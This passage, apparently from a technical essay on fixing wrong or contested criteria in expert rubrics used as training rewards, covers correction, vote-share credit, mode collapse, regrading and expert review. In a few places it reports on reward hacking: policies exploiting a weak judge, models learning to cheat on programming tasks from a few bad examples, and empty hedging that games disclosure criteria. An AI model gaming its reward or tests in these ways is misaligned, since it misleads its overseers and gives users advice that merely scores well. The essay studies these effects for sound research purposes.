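Correcting the criterion is the best choice if the right answer is known, since it removes the error and teaches the model the fact. The best evidence comes from a different field, training models to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for this task by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. These were real human errors, but they were far more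 common than the errors that audits have found in expert rubrics. Zhu and Kang also tested whether changing the training algorithm could make up for wrong answer keys. With half the keys wrong, none of the five alternatives did much better than ordinary GRPO.

**Deleting** the criterion also removes the error, and is safer when reviewers know that the criterion is wrong but not what should replace it. However, the policy can then give any dose, or invent one, without losing points. If a wrong dose would be dangerous, the rubric still needs a criterion that penalizes it.

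**Reversing the sign** works as well as correcting the criterion only if there are just two possible answers and every response has to give one of them, as in the pregnancy example. With a dose, it penalizes 10 mg but gives the same score to responses that say 20 mg, the correct 5 mg or no dose at all. It is also the riskiest remedy if the reviewers were mistaken, because the rubric would then penalize a correct answer. Rad and colleagues' formula implies that reversing the sign would turn harmful training into useful training, but nobody seems to have tested this on individual criteria. If the old dose of 10 mg is both common and dangerous, penalizing it makes most sense alongside a criterion that rewards 5 mg.

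**Reducing the points** for a wrong criterion leaves the error in place and, as the eight-answer example showed, may not even weaken its effect under GRPO. Setting the weights automatically has a similar limit. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each criterion reflects an answer's overall quality, using a model that assumes better answers are always more likely to meet a criterion. The model could therefore give a reversed criterion very little influence, but could never count it against an answer.

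**Rubric Dropout** randomly ignores 30 to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on the rest. Yang and colleagues designed it to stop policies from exploiting a weak judge. When they trained their largest model on medical rubrics without dropout, the training judge's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores peaked at around step 240 and then fell. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions.

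That gain is useful, but dropout doesn't repair a wrong criterion. If a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria, one of them wrong, and six are dropped at random at each step, the wrong criterion is active half the time. When active, it accounts for one-sixth of the reward, so its average share is still one-twelfth. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the overall scale of the expected advantages.

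Repetition within a rubric weakens dropout further. If three criteria express the same mistaken view and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar meanings and drops each group as a unit, which raises this to 50%. The same grouping could help reviewers find restatements of a criterion they have already rejected.

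Other automatic methods can miss wrong criteria because they solve different problems. *RAR^2* (2026) has the judge grade each criterion several times and drops those with unreliable verdicts. A criterion that requires exactly 10 mg would easily pass even if that dose were wrong, because the judge can apply it consistently. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, but it preserves what the original rubric was meant to require, so a mistaken requirement could remain.

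### Versions and regrading

Correcting a criterion changes the standard, so scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Suppose a 30-point rubric mistakenly awards 5 points for the wrong dose. Model A gives the right dose and scores 25. If the developer then corrects the rubric and tests only a new model B, which also gives the right dose and scores 30, B looks better than A although their answers may be equally good.

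German exam law deals with this problem by requiring examiners to apply the same standards to every candidate's answer. To do this with automated grading, Nagl proposes keeping one numbered version of each rubric, applying every correction to all the exam scripts, and using the same version of the automated judge throughout. Nobody has tested this procedure across scripts and versions, but the reasoning applies equally well to AI training.

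For every score, a developer would need to store the answer, the verdict on each criterion, and the versions of the rubric and the judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* points out that a rubric reward is a sum over named criteria, so the developer can trace a low reward to a particular criterion. If the developer deletes a criterion or changes its points, software can recalculate old scores from the stored verdicts. If the developer rewrites a criterion, the judge has to regrade the old answers, but only on that criterion.

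The correction should take effect between training steps, because grading half of the answers to a prompt with the old criterion and half with the corrected one would create score differences unrelated to the answers.

Regrading should cover everything that depended on the old scores. A developer may have used them to choose which version of the model to keep, or to select good answers as training examples for another model. Even a few bad examples can matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained six models on a set of examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating on a programming task. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. Selecting only examples that truly solved the task prevented this.

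New scores don't undo what the policy has already learned. Further training on the corrected criterion can help only if the policy still occasionally gives the right answer. If all eight sampled answers say 10 mg, all eight fail the corrected criterion, so their advantages on that item are zero. Rad and colleagues' model has the same limit, since reinforcement learning can't increase the probability of an answer the policy never produces.

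The developer should therefore sample many answers to the affected prompts and to new prompts on the same subject. If some are right, training can continue with the corrected rubric. If none are, the developer can return to a version of the model saved before the wrong criterion changed its answers, or train the current model directly on examples of the right answer before continuing with the corrected rubric.

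## What does a contested criterion do in training, and how should it be handled?

A developer can't correct a contested criterion the way they would correct a wrong dose, because experts haven't agreed on what should replace it. An example is the replacement criterion for patients like the woman with pancreatitis, "Advises against ivacaftor because the evidence is too weak." Position A is this advice, and position B is a closely monitored attempt at treatment.

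Training treats this criterion exactly like a wrong one, moving the policy toward A whenever the sampled answers differ. A patient who receives position A still gets advice a good doctor might give, so the harm is the loss of the alternative. Patients who see different doctors will hear both positions, but a policy that has learned A repeats it to everyone, including a patient who asks again hoping for a second opinion.

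The preference can also generalize beyond the cases the rubrics cover. If cautious specialists write rubrics for 200 rare diseases, and each rubric rewards advising against drugs with thin evidence, the model may become less likely to suggest off-label treatment for any condition, even though no expert chose that as a rule for all of medicine.

Models seem to lose variety when developers train them to be helpful assistants. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in several countries, before and after such training. They measured the distance between the two distributions of answers, with 0 meaning identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These models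 are old, their training didn't use expert rubrics, and the surveys covered the general public. The result therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in training with expert rubrics.

### Why credit by vote share doesn't produce proportional answers

One compromise is to credit each position in proportion to its support. If 70% of informed specialists favor A and 30% favor B, an answer earns 0.7 for A or 0.3 for B. One might hope that the trained policy would then give A about 70% of the time.

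It won't. If the policy gives A with probability p, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The average reward is highest when p is 1, meaning the policy always gives A. That policy averages 0.70, while one that gives A 70% of the time averages 0.58. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, so a better training algorithm with the same goal wouldn't prevent it.

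Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which slows the collapse. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula used earlier for errors among the best answers, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/b). Here b, earlier written β, is the strength of the penalty. For two positions, this gives

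odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(0.4/b)

where 0.4 is the difference between the two rewards. The table shows how often the policy ends up giving A.

| Credit for A and B | Starts at 50% A, b = 0.1 | Starts at 50% A, b = 0.5 | Starts at 10% A, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | over 99.9% | 88% | 45% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 98% | 69% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The 69% is close to the experts' split only by coincidence. With the same credit and penalty, a model that started at 10% ends at 20%. If the experts had split 90 to 10, a penalty of 0.5 would take an evenly divided model to 83%, not 90%. If the criterion is worth only 5 of a rubric's 30 points, the difference in total reward shrinks from 0.4 to 0.067, and even the weak penalty of 0.1 leaves A at 66%. The final mix therefore depends on the starting model, the penalty and the points as much as on what experts think.

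GRPO weakens the compromise further because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the difference in credit, as in the eight-answer example. If otherwise equal answers split evenly between A and B, credit of 0.7 and 0.3, or even 0.51 and 0.49, gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. A developer who grades by vote share and uses GRPO with its usual division is in effect rewarding one side.

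Another form of the penalty is largest when a policy abandons answers the starting model used to give. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that this form also fails to stop a policy from concentrating on the best-rewarded strategy. In the ivacaftor example, when b is 0.1 and the model starts evenly divided, the paper's formula puts A at 89% instead of 98%.

The developer can get proportional answers by changing the training goal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives it. When the policy is evenly divided, A's reward is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and B's is 0.6, so A becomes more common. If A reaches 90%, its reward is only 0.78 while B's is 3, so B becomes more common. The two balance at 70% and 30%. This method requires the developer to know the experts'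 shares and sort every sampled answer into A or B.

Equal credit is simpler, and in theory it doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. That is neutral only in a limited sense, since a model that began by giving A 95% of the time will keep doing so. The rest of the rubric also has to be neutral. An author who believes in A will probably have written other criteria about side effects and cost, and answers that advise against the drug meet those criteria more easily. Those criteria would still push the policy toward A.

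### A medical exam scored by vote share

Medical schools have used credit by vote share for decades in the script concordance test, which assesses how students reason when a case is uncertain. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how it works. A student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives a new piece of information. On a scale from -2 to +2, the student marks how much the information counts for or against the option. A panel of 10 to 20 experienced doctors answers the same questions separately, and each answer earns

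credit = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

If 15 doctors chose -2, two chose -1 and one chose 0, those answers get credit of 1, 0.13 and 0.06. A panel split 70 to 30 would give credit of 1 and 0.43. Used as training rewards, those values would favor the majority answer more strongly than 0.7 and 0.3 would, because they differ by 0.57 rather than 0.4.

Scoring by vote share also gives credit for experts' mistakes. Duggan and Charlin (2012), in *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning*, describe a question about a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Students had to judge whether areas of collapse on the chest X-ray made a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares airflow and blood flow in the lungs, more or less useful. The panel's responses gave both answers equal credit. Duggan and Charlin found that some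 of the experts didn't know the scan is less accurate in patients with collapsed areas of lung. The method would have given up to 0.87 of a mark to an unacceptable answer. They attribute such errors partly to specialization, since doctors can fall behind in areas at the edge of their work.

They left that question out of the exam, along with every other question on which the panel had split into two camps or scattered across the scale. They also dropped questions on which everyone agreed. On most of the remaining questions, experts' answers differed by a single point. The test was designed for uncertainty, but it didn't include the kind of split that makes a criterion contested. Duggan and Charlin weren't sure whether the rejected questions were good or bad.

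Students can also exploit the scoring. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalyzed one exam and found that a student who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real examinees. They recommended against this way of scoring. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, pointed out that the exam's panel had only eight members, and repeated the analysis on three exams with larger panels.

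| Exam | Random answers | Always 0 | Average of real examinees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 35.8 | 52.2 | 59.3 |
| Neurology | 35.9 | 53.2 | 67.9 |
| General surgery | 42.6 | 51.7 | 68.1 |

Always answering 0 was less successful here, although it slightly beat the average medical student on the radiation oncology exam. Its score on that exam fell well below the normal range once fewer than 7% of the questions had 0 as the panel's most common answer. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tried the strategy. A model in training is more likely to find such a strategy, because the model produces many answers and training reinforces whichever ones score best.

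*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* has since given language models the test, using 750 questions from ten medical datasets. According to The Gateway, OpenAI's o3 scored highest in the version published in 2025, with 67.8%, below senior medical students and practicing doctors. Today's models may do much better. A high score would show that a model weighs new information much as the panel does, including where the panel is mistaken. That is useful to measure, but training toward it is a bad idea until someone has checked the panel's reasons.

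### Seven ways to rewrite one criterion

The table gives seven ways to handle the criterion about ivacaftor.

| Option | What the rubric would contain | Best use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing on this point | Minor points | Careless answers lose nothing |
| Accept either position | "Advises against ivacaftor or supports a closely monitored attempt" | Reviewers know all the defensible positions | The starting model's preference remains |
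| Make it depend on context | "Supports a monitored attempt if the patient accepts unproven treatment, and otherwise advises against it" | A fact about the case settles the choice | The case may not include that fact |
| Reward the reasoning | "Weighs the weak evidence against the harm of repeated hospital stays" | Experts can check the reasons | A fluent argument can hide a serious error |
| Require disclosure | "Explains why specialists disagree about ivacaftor here" | The user has to make the decision | Empty hedging |
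| Score the spread | A target of 70 answers for A and 30 for B in 100 samples | Simulating a panel of experts | Chance decides what each patient hears |
| Keep one side | "Advises against ivacaftor, as this clinic's policy requires" | A shared convention or a local rule | The policy may apply it elsewhere |

Three of these options correspond to kinds of pluralism Sorensen and colleagues define. A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism answers from whichever perspective it is given, and a model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. These can conflict, since a model that explains both A and B every time can't also give A alone in 70% of its answers.

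Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second condition is too generous for expert rubrics. Many doctors believed in the 1990s that hormones prevented heart disease, and a view that popular could still count as reasonable long after a trial had refuted it. Reviewers should instead ask whether a position is defensible.

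### Deleting the criterion or accepting both positions

Deleting the criterion and rewriting it to accept either position both give A and B equal credit, but only the rewritten criterion penalizes answers that take neither position. If the criterion is deleted, an answer can recommend ivacaftor with no monitoring, or not mention the drug at all, without losing credit. Reviewers who have already asked two experts for their reasons know the main positions, so they can usually rewrite the criterion with little extra work.

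Its weakness is that it gives no credit for a reasonable position that nobody listed. For example, a doctor might reasonably refer the patient to a center that treats cystic fibrosis before deciding anything, and that answer would earn no points. Adding "or another well-supported position" leaves the judge to decide which other positions qualify, and the Thai bar exam study suggests that model judges may not recognize a sound minority view. The judge also needs an instruction to reject answers that recommend both courses at once, because they would otherwise meet the criterion however the judge read them.

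### Making the answer depend on the case

Some disputes shrink when the case includes more information. A patient who dreads another hospital stay may accept a drug with weak evidence, while another may want only proven treatments. If the case states what the patient wants, a criterion can reward the advice that fits, much as a conditional recommendation under GRADE leaves room for different choices. If the case doesn't say, the criterion should reward an answer that asks or gives advice for each possibility.

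Country is the most common missing fact. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria. Physicians wrote the case-specific criteria using guidelines and local practice, and the criteria shared across cases cover matters such as compliance with local regulations. Senior clinicians checked about a fifth of the candidate cases for the final set against Chinese and international guidelines.

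This is a sensible way to test an assistant for Chinese hospitals. Training a general model on the same criteria is riskier, because from any case that doesn't state where the patient lives, the model would learn Chinese practice as if it applied everywhere. It might learn to infer the country from the language of the question, which would fail for a Chinese speaker in Canada. Adding the country to every prompt would take almost no effort and would turn a local criterion into one that depends on stated context.

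Zheng and colleagues also had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of 30. The physicians who wrote them didn't necessarily dispute the other 20, since busy doctors write short answers that leave much out. Developers looking for contested criteria could start with those that physicians' answers contradict and set aside those the answers merely omit.

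Mutisya and colleagues want to solve a similar problem for African countries, where local guidelines can differ from those HealthBench's physicians know and neglected tropical diseases matter more. Two parts of their proposal would affect contested criteria very differently.

One option is to weight scores by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the evidence for A is somewhat better, so A earns 0.7 and B earns 0.3. As with expert votes, the policy learns to give A every time, because A always scores higher. B should earn nothing if the evidence makes it indefensible, but otherwise the weighting turns a modest difference in evidence into a firm rule.

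The other part, which lets the context of a case override the guideline, is more promising. For instance, a rubric could reward choosing an older drug when the case describes a clinic that can't get the recommended one. Mutisya and colleagues also want to keep the guidelines under version control, so a reviewer could see which edition a criterion came from. They present all this as a roadmap, so it still needs to be tested.

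Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that criteria tied to the details of a case would train a skill that models lack. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 when asked what guidelines recommend, but 0.182 to 0.447 on cases based on real laboratory results. In those cases, they were fairly good at finding the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to the right evidence (0.165). A criterion that rewards the guideline's usual advice for every patient does little to train that matching.

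### Rewarding reasons and disclosure

A criterion can reward good reasoning and leave the conclusion open, as German examiners must when a law student argues well for a defensible result. But it has to name the considerations that the reasoning should cover. A vague criterion such as "Gives a well-reasoned recommendation" makes it easy for the judge to reward style. Nagl reports that human graders give law exams higher marks for length and legal jargon, and that model judges also tend to favor long answers. A specific criterion such as "Notes that the direct evidence is one patient's recovery" is much harder to satisfy with style alone.

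Even then, one position may be easier to argue well. An answer that advises against ivacaftor can be complete in three sentences, while one that supports trying it also needs a plan for monitoring the patient and for stopping the drug. If answers advising against the drug earn full points more often, training will favor that position even though no criterion mentions it. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the average scores of good answers on each side.

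Requiring an answer to disclose the disagreement has a clearer advantage, because the patient learns that she has a choice. Reinforcement learning can teach models to do this. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train small models to present several perspectives on everyday social situations. The reward had three parts:

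- coverage: the share of a list of reference perspectives that the answer included
- uniqueness: the share of the answer's own perspectives that were distinct from one another
- a small bonus for following the required format

The program that scored coverage matched each perspective in an answer to at most one on the reference list, so a vague statement that resembled two views couldn't earn credit for both. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.2 on a test of coverage when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without that request. The trained model did worse on questions with ten reference perspectives (42.3) than on those with five (54.6).

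This reward suits questions about values better than questions for experts. An answer that covers all five perspectives on the reference list and adds five invented ones would get full marks for both coverage and uniqueness, as long as all ten were distinct. In medicine, that would reward a model for making up schools of thought. Sorensen and colleagues warn of the same danger, false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has. A medical rubric should also deduct points for presenting a position that no competent expert would defend.

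The other risk is empty hedging. "Experts disagree about this, so please ask your doctor" would satisfy a loosely worded disclosure criterion on almost any medical question. This is like marking 0 on every item of a script concordance test, and the remedy is similar. The training data should include many questions with settled answers, where a response loses points for claiming that experts disagree. The criterion should also require the response to explain why experts disagree and make a recommendation, as the shared criteria for aspirin and clopidogrel do.

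A criterion of this kind is hard for current models to meet. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (2026), language models gave dietary advice to patients with more than one illness, where some of the guidelines conflicted. The models scored lowest on the items about resolving the conflict. Ordinary preference training may not help much, because people tend to like assertive answers, as Sorensen and colleagues note.

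Disclosure also takes up space and attention. A clinician whose hemophilia patient is bleeding and losing blood pressure needs to know whom to call and what to give. A paragraph about a dispute over the second-best drug would get in the way, so a rubric for an emergency should require disclosure only when it could change what the clinician does next.

### Matching the spread of expert opinion

Developers could also grade a whole set of answers by how closely it matches the range of views among experts. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* made this comparison for three models, using the votes of an international panel of breast cancer specialists. On yes-or-no questions, the typical gap between a model's proportions and the panel's was 22 to 30 percentage points.

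Repeated answers from one model also tend to vary less than the opinions of a group of experts. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, 24 pathology experts reached agreement on 78.3% of 180 questions. Five answers from GPT-4 to the same question agreed on at least 93% of the questions, even at the setting that produces the most variety. Asking one model the same question many times is therefore a poor substitute for a panel, at least with models of GPT-4's generation.

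A model trained to match the spread of expert opinion could help rubric makers find contested criteria before anyone trains on them. It makes little sense for advising patients, because two women with the same illness and the same wishes could get opposite recommendations, and neither would learn that the other answer existed. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

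The target is also hard to measure. If 14 of 20 specialists favor A, the true share among all specialists could plausibly be between 48% and 85%, so the panel is too small to support training a policy to give A exactly 70% of the time.

### Keeping one side on purpose

Sometimes everyone benefits from using the same convention, even if another would have been just as good. Engineers who compare fatigue limits need to use the same number of load cycles, but it matters less whether they choose one million or ten million. Similarly, a hospital may let only a specialist clinic start off-label treatment. An assistant that works for the hospital should follow this rule, and a doctor who would have preferred a different rule can still accept the reason for having one.

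The prompt should state the convention, for example "assume 10⁷ cycles" or "follow the attached clinic policy". The policy then learns to follow a stated rule, which is useful with other rules too. If only the rubric contains the convention, the policy learns that 10⁷ is correct in general and may use it for a customer whose standard is 10⁶. An expert's personal preference, however strong, isn't enough reason to keep a criterion that takes one side, because users gain nothing from adopting that preference.

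### A replacement for the ivacaftor criterion

No single option suits the ivacaftor case, but several work well together. Suppose the original criterion was worth 10 points. A reviewer could replace it with these:

- "States that the direct evidence is one similar patient's recovery": +3
- "Explains why some specialists would still try ivacaftor and others would wait": +3
- "Recommends one course and explains which of the patient's wishes would change that advice": +4
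- "Claims that ivacaftor is proven to work, or proven not to work, for this condition": -5

Four possible answers show the difference:

| Answer | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting, and explains the evidence, the dispute and what would change the advice | 10 | 10 |
| Supports a monitored attempt, with the same explanations | 0 | 10 |
| Advises against the drug because only one patient is known to have recovered | 10 | 3 |
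| States that experts disagree and that the patient should ask her doctor | 0 | 0 |

The first two answers now get the same advantage, so training no longer favors either position. Both also score higher than the third answer, which gives defensible advice but leaves the patient unaware that she has a choice. The fourth still earns nothing, because it gives no reason for the disagreement and no recommendation.

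## What should be done while a criterion's status is unresolved?

The replacement criteria for ivacaftor depend on a finding that both positions are defensible. Developers often have to act without that finding, because the experts haven't replied yet or because a third reader couldn't decide. Training continues in the meantime, and the developer can make two opposite mistakes.

One mistake is to treat a wrong criterion as contested. Suppose someone objects to a criterion that requires 10 mg of a drug when the correct dose is 5 mg, and a reviewer dismisses the objection as a difference of opinion. If the rubric then accepts both doses, the model can go on recommending 10 mg. If the rubric instead awards points for explaining why specialists disagree, the result is worse, because the model learns to tell patients about a dispute that doesn't exist.

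The other mistake is to treat a contested criterion as wrong. A reviewer who would try ivacaftor might delete the advice against it and reward only responses that recommend trying it. Training would then move the model away from a position that good doctors hold. This mistake is probably harder to discover later, because people are less likely to recheck a criterion marked "corrected" than one marked "contested".

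### What each choice costs

Suppose the developer can keep the criterion, neutralize it by accepting either position, or reverse it by rewarding the opposite one. The losses below are invented for illustration.

| | If it is wrong | If it is contested | If it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutralize | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reverse | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Keeping a wrong criterion has a loss of 10 because it trains the policy to make an error. Neutralizing the criterion has a loss of 2 because this stops reinforcing the error but doesn't penalize it. Neutralizing a correct criterion has a loss of 4 because the policy no longer learns something correct from it.

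The expected loss from a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If keeping a criterion causes a loss of 10 when it is wrong, 3 when it is contested and 0 when it is correct, and the probabilities of those cases are 30%, 40% and 30%, the expected loss from keeping it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2.

| Chance of wrong, contested, correct | Keep | Neutralize | Reverse |
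|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 5%, 10%, 85% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.8 |

Neutralizing is clearly best in the first row, and that doesn't depend much on the invented 4. Even if the loss from dropping a correct criterion were 10, the same as from reversing it, the loss from neutralizing would be 3.6, and it would still be the best option. In the second row, the developer should leave the criterion alone. Neutralizing every questioned criterion would therefore do harm if most of them were sound.

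Reversing a criterion requires much stronger evidence than neutralizing it. If the criterion can only be wrong or correct, then under these losses neutralizing is better than keeping it once the chance that it is wrong passes one in three, but reversing is the best choice only once that chance passes three in four.

Neutralizing a criterion should also not involve adding a reward for answers that disclose a disagreement. That reward is a good option once reviewers have established that the disagreement is real, but before then it would rest on a claim nobody has checked.

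### When is another expert worth paying for?

An expert's opinion is useful only if it could change what the developer does. Suppose an expert identifies a criterion's true status 80% of the time and gives each of the two wrong verdicts 10% of the time. Acting on this expert's verdict lowers the expected loss from 1.8 to 1.02 in the first row of the table, but only from 0.80 to 0.79 in the second.

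The second saving is tiny because the criterion is probably correct whatever the expert concludes. Even after a verdict of "wrong", the criterion has a 30% chance of being wrong, a 7% chance of being contested and a 63% chance of being correct, so the expected loss from keeping it is almost the same as from neutralizing it. But a second, independent expert would now be worth 1.83, since that opinion could settle the matter.

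If the developer would pay $200 to avoid one unit of cost, these savings are worth $156, $2 and $366. Twenty minutes of an attorney's time, at the rate quoted earlier, costs about $133. So it makes sense to pay an expert to review a criterion already in serious doubt, and to find such criteria with a cheap check, such as a model's review. These figures depend on the two opinions being independent. If the expert tends to make the same mistakes as the model, the second opinion is worth less.

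The order of review should depend on how often sampled answers differ on a criterion, as well as on how doubtful the criterion is, because a criterion changes the policy only when the answers differ on it. Suppose two criteria have the same 30-40-30 chances, but answers to the same prompt differ on the first in 60% of groups and on the second in 5%. If the losses shrink in proportion to these rates, an expert's opinion is worth 0.47 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Review should start with criteria like the first, especially those that are the only remaining difference between answers, because GRPO then bases the whole advantage on them. A developer who stores the verdict on each criterion can list these automatically, and should update the list during training because the differences shift as the policy improves.

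This ordering can give dangerous errors low priority. If all eight answers give the wrong 10 mg dose, a criterion that requires 10 mg has no effect on training and ranks last, even though the policy is giving dangerous advice. Criteria about doses and emergencies need a separate review.

### Two benchmarks with opposite defaults

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for handling unresolved criteria in training rubrics, but two teams have had to decide what to do with doubtful exam questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam into three groups.

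| Status | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Zhai and colleagues count a question as verified only if experts find positive evidence that both the question and its answer are sound, not merely if they find no fault. If a question is faulty, two expert teams separately propose repairs that preserve what it was meant to test, and another group of experts chooses between the repairs or combines them. A question stays uncertain if settling it would take unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source, knowledge the reviewers lack, or agreement among experts who currently disagree. Zhai and colleagues still publish uncertain questions, and label each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

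Those labels would suit rubrics well. The next reviewer could learn from a label such as "Uncertain: experts disagree; needs a pancreatitis specialist" why a criterion is unresolved and whom to consult. The team repaired questions only in fields where it could check the answers reliably, and sent questions from fields with weaker standards of proof to the uncertain group, so the 689 questions in that group aren't a count of contested ones. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers couldn't settle about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities, but they settled nearly all of those in mathematics. Some of that gap must come from differences in what the team could check.

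Zhai and colleagues justify their caution by arguing that a flawed question distorts comparisons between models, while leaving out a good one mostly makes the test smaller. That is right for a test, but the same default does more harm in training, because the model also doesn't learn what the omitted criterion would have taught it.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) started from the opposite default in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark built by 22 research groups. They tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then picked the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. Experts from 17 groups reviewed these questions in shuffled order, without knowing how the models had done, and cast 231 votes to retain, revise or remove them.

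The panel reached consensus on a question if at least three experts voted and at least two-thirds of them agreed on whether it needed a change. If they agreed that it did, the team revised the question unless more experts voted to remove it than to revise it. A split panel sent the question back for revision. A question with fewer than three votes and no objection stayed in.

| | Retain | Revise | Remove |
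|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest models correct | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| All models correct | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues left the 21 questions that needed changes out of the scores. They plan to reinstate the 19 marked for revision once experts have repaired them. The 340 questions that the panel never saw still counted toward the scores.

Under the two-thirds threshold, a panel of three always reaches a consensus because one side must have at least two votes. If 30% of all experts would object to a question, a panel of three will vote to keep it 78% of the time. A panel of five needs four votes for a consensus, so it will keep the question 53% of the time, and 44% of the time it will split and send the question for revision. Anyone who applies this rule to contested criteria should require at least five votes or let one well-reasoned objection block a consensus.

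The audits described earlier suggest that most expert criteria resemble the second row of the cost table, so a developer can reasonably keep them until something raises a doubt. A serious flag moves a criterion toward the first row. In BioEVAL, 16 of the 20 questions that models mostly failed needed changes, compared with 5 of the 20 that all the models passed. The stricter default, neutralizing a criterion until someone shows that it is sound, makes more sense for flagged criteria.

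While the review is pending, software can leave the criterion out of both the points earned and the total. Nagl recommends that graders record "uncertain" separately from "not met". The same distinction is useful here, because otherwise doubt about the rubric may later look like a failure by the model.

### Should the author decide?

Someone has to rule on the objection, and the criterion's author is the obvious choice. German law requires examiners to reconsider their own grading when a candidate objects. BVerwG's *Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (2019), a judgment by the Federal Administrative Court, concerns a student interpreter who had failed the final attempt at an oral exam. The university rejected the student's objections without asking all the examiners to respond. A lower court accepted this because the examiners had already given written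 reasons for the grade. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed. It held that a candidate needs those reasons to object properly, and that the examiners then have to answer the objection.

An objection only has to cast doubt on the reasons for a specific judgment to require reconsideration, though a general complaint that the marking was too strict is not enough. Each examiner must then reconsider the judgment independently, decide whether to stand by it, and explain why, without changing their underlying standards. Neither the exam office nor a court may sort the objections first and pass on only the good ones.

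Most of this would transfer easily to rubrics. A criterion's author would have to act on a specific objection, such as "the source for this dose has been withdrawn," but not on a general complaint such as "this rubric is too harsh." If one expert wrote the criterion and another reviewed it, each should answer the objection in writing before they confer. They should also answer quickly. By the time the student's case reached the court, more than six years had passed and one examiner could no longer fully remember the exam, so the court ordered a new exam. An author who records the reasons for a criterion when writing it won't have to reconstruct them later.

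A criterion's author knows what it was for and can often fix it in a minute, but people tend to defend their own work. In *Replik auf Unger*, Morgenroth points out that the same examiner has to reconsider the grade, whereas a judge must be uninvolved, and argues that reconsideration is therefore part of grading, not legal protection. A rubric needs independent review too. The author should be free to withdraw or reword a criterion, but if the author stands by it, another expert should decide whether the opposing position is defensible.

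### Should the developer decide?

There are good reasons to let the developer neutralize a criterion temporarily. The developer sees every rubric, can find other copies of the same mistake, and is responsible for what the model tells people. It can also act at once, while outside experts may take weeks.

A developer has an interest in whether a criterion counts as contested, which weakens the case for letting the developer decide. Suppose a rubric penalizes an assistant for failing to send a user with chest pain to emergency care, and the developer finds that users dislike these warnings. The developer could raise the assistant's score and please users by calling the criterion "contested", without anyone having to argue that the warning is mistaken.

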